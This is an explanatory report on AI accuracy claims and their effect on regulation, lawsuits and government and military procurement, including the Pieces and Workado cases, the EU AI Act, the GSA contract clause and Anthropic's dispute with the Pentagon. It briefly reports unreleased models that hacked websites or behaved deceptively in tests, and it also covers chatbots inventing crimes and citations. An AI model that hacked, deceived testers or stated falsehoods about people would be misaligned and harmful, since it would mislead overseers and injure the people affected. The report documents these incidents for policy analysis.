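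5. Who chose the questions, and do they resemble the ones that users will ask? Microsoft's 83% for diagnosis, for example, comes from written cases.
6. Did the model have the same tools and effort setting that users will have?
7. Who graded the answers, and how often was the grader wrong?
8. How many of the errors could have caused serious harm?

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra includes an "internal hallucination benchmark" that probably measures false claims about the model's own abilities, such as claiming to have a tool it lacks, and not errors about law or medicine. Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%, where lower is better. The table lists this result under alignment. Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI describes a test of "capability-hallucination" in which Astra was a third as likely as Sol to misrepresent what it could do, and the two benchmark scores differ by almost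 exactly that factor. The 4.2% is therefore probably not the share of Astra's factual statements that are false.

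## How do accuracy claims shape regulation?

Regulators and courts deal with accuracy in three main ways. They can punish a company for advertising a figure it can't support, require it to measure and declare its accuracy in advance, or make it pay when a false answer harms someone. Governments also use accuracy claims when deciding which AI products to allow or restrict.

### Punishing unsupported claims

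American regulators can act against misleading accuracy figures under existing consumer protection law, which forbids deceptive advertising. The best-known case about hallucination rates concerns Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI product summarized patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 (the same number), according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

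At least four major Texas hospitals were using Pieces's product. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated and found that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals, according to his office's September 2024 press release. The release didn't include a measured error rate, so the public can't tell how far off the figures were. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said that its figures were correct and that the release misrepresented its agreement with the state.

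The claim would have been very hard to support, whatever the true rate was. By the rule of three, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. It had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough material, but at five minutes each, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time reviewer. If the rate referred to sentences instead of summaries, 10,000 summaries of 30 sentences each would have been enough, but the same rate would then allow a severe error in about one summary in 3,300.

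Disproving such a claim takes far less work. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000 summaries, a regulator who checked 1,000 of them at random would have only a 1% chance of finding a severe error, so finding one would be strong evidence against the claim. There was also reason to doubt the claim from the start. Asgari and colleagues found a major hallucination in about one in 155 sentences in their study of medical notes. That is about 650 times the rate Pieces advertised, even if Pieces was counting sentences rather than summaries. The products and definitions differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that Pieces was wrong, but it would have justified asking how the company got its figure.

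The settlement requires Pieces, if it advertises a metric, to disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024). Pieces must also tell customers about known or foreseeable harmful uses of its products. It paid no penalty. These duties run through 2029, with periodic monitoring by the state, according to Rangel (2024) in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*.

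The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, brought a similar case against Workado in 2025. Workado's product detects whether a person or an AI wrote a text, rather than answering questions, and the company advertised it as more than 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), testing put its accuracy on AI-generated text outside academic writing at about 53%. A customer who submitted 100 AI-written blog posts would have expected the detector to miss about two, but it would have missed about 47.

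The FTC alleged that the developers had trained the underlying model to classify only academic text, whereas Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. Even if the claimed 98% accuracy had been true for student essays, these customers could have learned very little from it about how the detector would perform on their own texts. A small test can also expose an exaggeration this large. A detector with 53% accuracy would misclassify about nine of 20 texts, and one with 98% accuracy would make that many errors less than once in a billion such tests.

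In such cases the FTC can act if the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim, without having to establish the true error rate. The commissioners voted 3–0 for a final order that forbids Workado from advertising the effectiveness of its AI detectors without "competent and reliable evidence", according to the FTC's announcement. The company must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. The terms the FTC published for comment also required the company to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim.

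The FTC is now investigating much larger companies, though mainly over other matters. It opened a consumer protection probe in the summer of 2026 and later confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It sent the subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency requested marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy. The incidents that prompted the probe involved unreleased models that hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, not false answers to users.

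On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands, although the agency didn't name them. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. The FTC has announced no charges against Anthropic. It has asked for marketing materials, so it could go on to examine accuracy claims, but so far the probe is not evidence that any of those claims are false.

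A company can avoid most of the legal risk of accuracy claims by giving no figures. US law generally tolerates vague praise, so a claim that a model is "more dependable" is much harder to challenge than a claim of 98% accuracy. The Pieces settlement likewise requires the company to explain a metric only if it advertises one. If regulators punish bad numbers but not vague claims, some companies will test their models better, but others will stop publishing numbers.

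### Setting accuracy duties in advance

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to declare the accuracy of "high-risk" AI systems, whether or not they advertise it. This legal category includes AI used in hiring, policing, courts, essential services and medical devices. *Article 15* requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life, but the Act sets no minimum percentage. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art, so the standard should rise as products improve.

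The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must put in the instructions for use:

- the level of accuracy that it found in testing and that users can expect, and the metrics it used;
- any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that level;
- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

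Choosing the metric is harder than it may seem. Take software that decides how urgently patients need care, which the Act lists as high-risk when it is for emergencies. Suppose a provider tests it on 1,000 patients, with these invented results:

| | Emergency | Not an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to emergency care | 80 | 30 |
| Told to wait | 20 | 870 |

Suppose triage software assesses 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are emergencies. It is right about 950 patients, so its accuracy is 95%, but it misses 20 of the emergencies. Software that told everyone to wait would be 90% accurate and miss all 100. The EU AI Act doesn't specify which accuracy metric the provider must declare, and Article 15 only instructs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The provider would probably have to mention the missed emergencies as a known risk to health,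 but a hospital would still need to look beyond the accuracy figure.

The Act's high-risk category also leaves out many uses in which people rely on chatbots. A tool that helps a judge research the law counts as high-risk, but the same tool in a law firm generally doesn't. A general-purpose chatbot is usually outside the category too, even if people ask it about their symptoms or taxes.

None of these accuracy duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. Lawmakers postponed the duties because many of the technical standards and guidelines that companies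 need to comply were unfinished. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant after three months, and at that pace a developer could go through five models before the first deadline.

### False statements about named people

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires organizations that handle personal data to keep it accurate, and this duty applies to chatbots of every kind. It covers only information about people, so it doesn't extend to a wrong drug dose or an invented court case.

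Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reports that the answer said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third, and sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened. But the answer also correctly gave the number and gender of his children and his home town, according to Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*. An acquaintance who recognized these details would have had more reason to believe the rest.

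The campaign group noyb took his case to the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to stop producing inaccurate results. OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that it was working to reduce hallucinations, according to a statement republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In its complaint, noyb (2025) accepts that web search may have made the output less likely to recur, but argues that the original conversation still exists.

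OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT's output may not be accurate. According to noyb, this warning is no defense and amounts to an admission that OpenAI can't comply with the GDPR. That argument goes too far if it means that any model capable of error is illegal, because no developer could meet that standard. The GDPR requires reasonable steps to correct inaccurate data. One obvious step is for developers to train models to abstain when asked about private individuals, because models have little or no information about most of them.

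A low average error rate wouldn't settle noyb's case about ChatGPT. Even if ChatGPT invented a crime in only one of a million answers about people, that answer would still be false. The Irish data protection authority has led the case since June 2025, and noyb listed it as pending 20 months after filing it.

### Making someone pay for a false answer

A person who loses money by relying on a false answer can sue the business that provided it. The leading example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, passengers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, allowed no refunds after travel.

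Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was false, that the airline had been careless about its accuracy, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

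Most importantly, the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of an airline's website against another. Courts do expect lawyers to check the cases a chatbot gives them, because verifying citations is part of a lawyer's job. The tribunal's decision isn't binding on other courts, and it provides little evidence of how reliable language models are. The customer used the chatbot in November 2022, before companies commonly used such models for customer service, and the tribunal received no evidence of how the chatbot worked.

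Defamation suits are harder to win in the United States. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the summary falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon discovered that this was untrue and didn't publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen the company's warnings, wouldn't have taken the output as fact. It also found that Walters had no recoverable damages and hadn't proved negligence, giving weight to unrebutted expert testimony that OpenAI led the industry in trying to reduce such errors.

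In September 2025, a court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely claimed that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money. In Germany, a plaintiff who only wants to stop a false statement doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

The same warning to users helped to defeat a claim for damages in Georgia, while noyb is using it as evidence that OpenAI breaks European law. The American defense may weaken as models improve, because a court can less easily justify expecting people to doubt a tool that is nearly always right and that its developer advertises as dependable.

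Liability gives a business a reason to prevent costly errors but may do little about small ones. Suppose an airline's chatbot answers a million questions a year, one answer in a thousand is wrong, and a tenth of those errors lead to an award the size of Moffatt's. The airline would pay about C$65,000 a year, which could easily be less than a better system would cost. It would probably pay even less, because few people go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars.

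### When governments rely on accuracy claims

Salaudeen and colleagues warn that governments are already making high-stakes regulatory decisions based on questionable interpretations of benchmark results. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot program in which an AI system from Doctronic could renew certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. According to Politico, Doctronic had shown state regulators a comparison on 500 urgent-care cases, in which its treatment plans matched the physicians' 99.2% of the time.

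That result is encouraging, but it doesn't directly support the decision. It measures agreement with physicians, who can be wrong too, and deciding how to treat an urgent-care patient is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug. Even at 99.2% agreement, the system and the physicians disagreed in four cases, and the harm depends on what they disagreed about. Rather than rely only on the company's figure, Utah required physicians to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Even if they found no errors in a class, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, but the evidence would come from the task the state was permitting.

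Benchmark results can also lead to stricter regulation. Under the AI Act, the Commission may consider them when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model has extra duties, including assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. A high score can therefore help a company sell its model and give regulators a reason to supervise it. However, these benchmarks measure what a model can do, not how often it states falsehoods. A developer could become subject to these duties because its model is very capable and still have no obligation to declare the model's error rate on medical questions.

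The postponement of the high-risk duties shows that a lack of agreed accuracy measures can also loosen regulation. Providers can't easily demonstrate an "appropriate" level of accuracy until there is an agreed way to measure it. Companies that want to avoid the duties therefore have a reason to work slowly on the standards, though there is no evidence that any did.

### How much proof should regulators require?

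The best argument for requiring strong proof before release is that regulators otherwise act late, and only if someone notices the error. Pieces' product was already in use in several hospitals when Texas investigated, and Holmen's complaint is still undecided. A patient whose notes contain an invented diagnosis may never find out. Patients also don't choose the software, so they can't protect themselves by demanding better evidence. Developers can test a product before anyone depends on it, and they will have more reason to pay for the tests if they can't sell the product without them.

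But requiring strict proof can also lead to deaths if it keeps out a tool that is better than current practice. In the Nairobi trial, AI Consult prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits. If that rate held, clinics with 40,000 visits a year would make nearly 2,900 more treatment errors for each year a regulator delayed the tool. Many of those errors would be harmless, but a regulator who required proof that more patients recovered would have had to wait for a much larger trial.

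A fixed limit on errors is a poor solution because the right limit depends on what would happen without the tool. A regulator that allowed only tools with a serious error rate below 0.1% would reject one with a rate of 1%, even if the clinicians who would otherwise do the work were wrong 5% of the time. Requiring the tool to beat current practice avoids this mistake, but someone then has to measure how often people err, which hospitals and law firms rarely do. The comparison must also test the tool with the people who will use it, because they may get much less from a model than its own scores suggest, as members of the public did in Bean's study.

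The proof required should also depend on the possible harm and on how easily people can catch an error. A tool that drafts appointment reminders can reasonably go on sale after a small test. For a tool that recommends doses, a regulator could require a trial against current practice, then allow a limited release in which professionals check a random sample of its output. Such checks can detect errors too rare for any trial of affordable size to find. If Pieces had checked 1% of its 5.4 million summaries and found no severe errors, it could have claimed a severe error rate below about 1 in 18,000. That claim would have been much weaker than the one it advertised, but hospitals would have had good reason to believe it.

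## How do accuracy claims shape what governments and armed forces buy?

Governments now ask for truthful answers from the models they buy, but they seldom set a limit on how often a model can be wrong. Most of the evidence they see comes from the vendor. In defense, the main dispute of 2026 was over who decides what a model is reliable enough to do. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then excluded Claude from its systems.

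### What a buyer can know before signing

A government buyer can read the vendor's figures, consult public benchmarks or run its own trial. The vendor's figures are free, but the vendor chose the questions and the baseline. A public benchmark compares models on equal terms, but its questions may not resemble the buyer's work. For example, a planning office that wants summaries of objections to building projects will learn little from AA-Omniscience, which tests what a model remembers. Claude Fable 5.2 leads that test but often hallucinated when it worked from legal files.

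The office would learn more by giving a few shortlisted models 200 of its own files and having planners mark the summaries. This test could expose a bad tool but couldn't prove that one is safe, because even if the planners found no serious errors, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

Open Contracting Partnership's *AI basics*, a guide for public buyers, warns that no model is free of hallucination and advises buyers to budget for staff to check the output. This can cost far more than the software. In September 2025, xAI agreed to supply its model Grok to US agencies for 18 months at $0.42 per agency (Hickok, 2026, *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*). If an agency used such a model to draft 100,000 letters a year and staff spent three minutes checking each one, they would need 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people.

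### Writing accuracy into a contract

Suppose a housing agency wants a model to draft replies to tenants' questions about rent support, using the agency's rulebook. Its contract could include these terms:

| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Draft replies based on the rules in force that day |
| Sample | 3,000 questions picked at random from last year's letters, which the vendor has not seen |
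| Error | A reply that contradicts the rules, cites a rule that doesn't support it, or omits a condition the tenant needs to know |
| Severity | Serious if a tenant who followed the reply could lose money or a home; otherwise minor |
| Limits | Serious errors in under 0.5% of replies, minor errors in under 5%, no answer in at most 15% |
| Grading | Two caseworkers mark each reply separately and a third settles disagreements; the vendor may contest a verdict |
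| Retest | A fresh sample before a new model version goes into use |

The limit on unanswered questions matters because a model could otherwise meet the error limits by declining to answer anything.

The agency also needs a pass mark that allows for chance. A limit of 0.5% corresponds to 15 serious errors in 3,000 replies, but a tool that made 14 could easily have a true rate above the limit. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, the agency should accept at most eight errors. A tool with a true rate of 0.5% would then have about a 4% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 0.1% would almost certainly pass. A smaller test would reject more good tools. With only 1,500 questions, the pass mark would be two errors, and about one in five tools with a true rate of 0.1% would fail by chance.

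If each caseworker spends five minutes on a reply, marking the sample takes 500 hours. If the vendor replaced the model every three months, the agency would spend 2,000 hours a year on retests. It could save time by running an automatic checker on the replies and having people mark only those it flags and a random sample of the rest.

The agency also needs access to the new model before the vendor withdraws the old one. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, proposed this in a draft contract clause in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required vendors to make a reasonable effort to offer both models side by side for 30 days before replacing a major version and 15 days before replacing a minor one. The housing agency would need about three people working full time to mark 3,000 replies twice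 within 30 days.

### What the rules require

US rules are much less specific than this example. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), directs agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality. The order's examples, such as a model that changed the race of historical figures in images, concern race and gender, but the first principle would also cover an invented court case.

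No current model always answers truthfully, so agencies need some way to decide what is good enough. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to request at least four things from a vendor:

- a policy on acceptable uses;
- a model, system or data card, which often includes benchmark scores;
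- resources that help people use the model properly;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency may request more, including accuracy scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions. But the memo sets no minimum score and leaves each agency to judge whether the documents show compliance.

Hickok objects that this lets vendors evaluate themselves. An earlier budget office memo requires independent evaluation of AI systems, but the December memo does not mention it. Hickok also points out that agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most leading developers already had contracts. Hickok further complains that reports of bad answers go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest. The memo partly addresses this by requiring agencies to create their own reporting process for staff, but it does not require one for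 the public.

GSA's final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, requires vendors to make "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritize accuracy, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). A vendor could make such efforts and still supply a model that gets a tenth of its answers wrong. The clause's other provisions are more useful. They let the government run its own automated tests of truthfulness and suspend a model at any time, and they require vendors to report within seven days any material change that makes a model's answers less truthful.

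The drafts of the clause would not have required the government to disclose its test questions (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Secrecy stops developers from training a model on the test, but it also stops them from pointing out mistakes in the answer key, like those that GPT-6 Astra exposed in the physics test TheoPhysEval. The government could reduce this problem by showing vendors the questions their model failed and then replacing those questions.

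If the government terminates an order because the vendor broke the rules, the clause caps the vendor's liability for the cost of removing the model at 25% of the order's value. On a $0.42 order, that would be about 10 cents. A vendor selling at such prices would have more reason to worry about losing future business than about the penalty.

The European Union's model contractual clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025, are closer to the housing agency's contract. In the version for high-risk systems, the buyer and supplier record the required accuracy levels, and how to measure them, in an annex. The clauses are optional, and public bodies that use them still have to work out the levels themselves.

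### Errors and savings in use

Work that governments buy from people can also contain a model's errors. The Australian government paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report on the system that penalizes jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the report came out in July 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also attributed an invented quotation to a court judgment. A corrected version in October disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, and the firm agreed to repay the last installment of its fee. The department maintained that the report's recommendations had not changed.

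GSA's new clause would probably not cover a report like this. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the clause does not apply when a contractor uses a model only in its internal systems. A government that buys reports therefore needs a separate term, such as one requiring the consultant to disclose any use of AI and confirm that someone has opened every source. Checking 150 references at ten minutes each would take 25 hours, and that labour would be a small part of the cost of an A$440,000 report.

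Staff can also introduce errors through everyday office software. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police in England, Craig Guildford, told Parliament that Microsoft Copilot had produced a false item in a police intelligence report. The force had used the report to support banning fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. The report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Guildford had previously believed the item came from a Google search, so the force had not kept track of where its evidence came from. The report contained other inaccuracies, and there is no way to know whether officials would have allowed the fans in without this one.

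Government trials have also reported benefits. About 20,000 British civil servants tried Copilot for three months in late 2024 and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found that Copilot sped up some writing tasks, but found no evidence that it made the department more productive. Neither result accounts for the effects of errors that nobody noticed. If correcting one such error later takes ten hours, an employee who saves 26 minutes a day would lose the whole benefit by making one every 23 working days.

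### Anthropic and the Pentagon

GSA's March draft would also have licensed the government to use a model for "any lawful Government purpose" and stopped models from refusing tasks because of a vendor's policies. A similar demand had already caused a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic would not permit two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

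Only the objection to fully autonomous weapons was about reliability. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defines these as weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports partly autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, and accepts that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defense. But he argues that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. He offered to work with the department on improving reliability, but says it had not accepted.

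The statement is weak evidence about weapons because it gives no error rate, describes no test and does not specify how reliable a model would have to be. It gains some credibility because Anthropic was acting against its own commercial interest, risking a $200 million military contract, according to Nolan (2026), *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*. Tests of factual accuracy also give reason for caution, since several leading models still tend to guess when they lack a fact, but those tests don't measure how well a model distinguishes a tank from a bus.

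The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to remove people from targeting decisions or conduct mass surveillance, Nolan reports. It still insisted on the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Under Secretary Emil Michael accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. If the Pentagon had no such plans, Anthropic's restrictions would barely have limited it at first. But the two sides could later have disagreed about what counts as "autonomous", and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to settle that question.

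On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny reports that Michael's supporting memo cited Anthropic's ability to change the model's guardrails and its internal numbers. The memo also mentioned an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which made Michael doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and denied having any remote "kill switch".

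A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted the concern that an overly restricted model could shut down and cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions the government dislikes. The court did not decide whether models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

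At the hearing in May, two of the judges had also treated the unpredictability of AI as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Rao as calling the model "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had given unreliability as a reason to keep people in control of weapons, and the judges were now using it against Claude. But this argument can't justify replacing Claude with another language model, which would be unpredictable too, so the Pentagon's case for doing that depends on trusting one vendor more than another.

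In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

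### Maven and the school in Minab

The US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. The US military confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. One of these tools was Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

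One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but nobody has established that a language model contributed to this strike. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Outdated intelligence could have caused the error without any hallucination. If an old record listed the building as a military site, even an accurate summary of it would have repeated the mistake. To find out what happened, investigators would need to know which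 records the system used, what it produced, and what the people who approved the strike saw.

They would also need to know how long those people had. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had shared the work equally around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. That may be enough to confirm the location of a known missile launcher, but not to discover that a building has become a school. Human approval is a weak safeguard if the reviewers see only the outdated record that the software used.

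### The case for military use

There are good arguments for using AI in war despite its errors. Human analysts and soldiers make mistakes too, especially when they are tired or under fire. A system that identified targets more accurately than they do could save civilians as well as soldiers. Speed can also save lives, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile.

Supporters of the Pentagon also make an argument about authority. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Commanders do need to know what their equipment will do, and elected governments are more accountable to the public than software companies are. But authority over how a model is used doesn't make the model more accurate. A government that overrides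 a supplier's warning about reliability becomes responsible for testing whether the warning was correct.

Vought's memo doesn't require such tests from the military. Its rules on truthfulness don't bind national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply them where practicable. Other policies cover these systems, including a Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons.

An armed force could test a targeting system on past cases where the truth is now known, including buildings that had changed use. It could then compare the system's errors with those of analysts who had the same records and the same time. To show that the system mistakes fewer than one civilian site in 1,000 for a military one, the force would have to test it on about 3,000 civilian sites without an error. Even that result could soon be out of date, because enemies move and disguise their equipment, and civilians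 move into buildings that soldiers have left.
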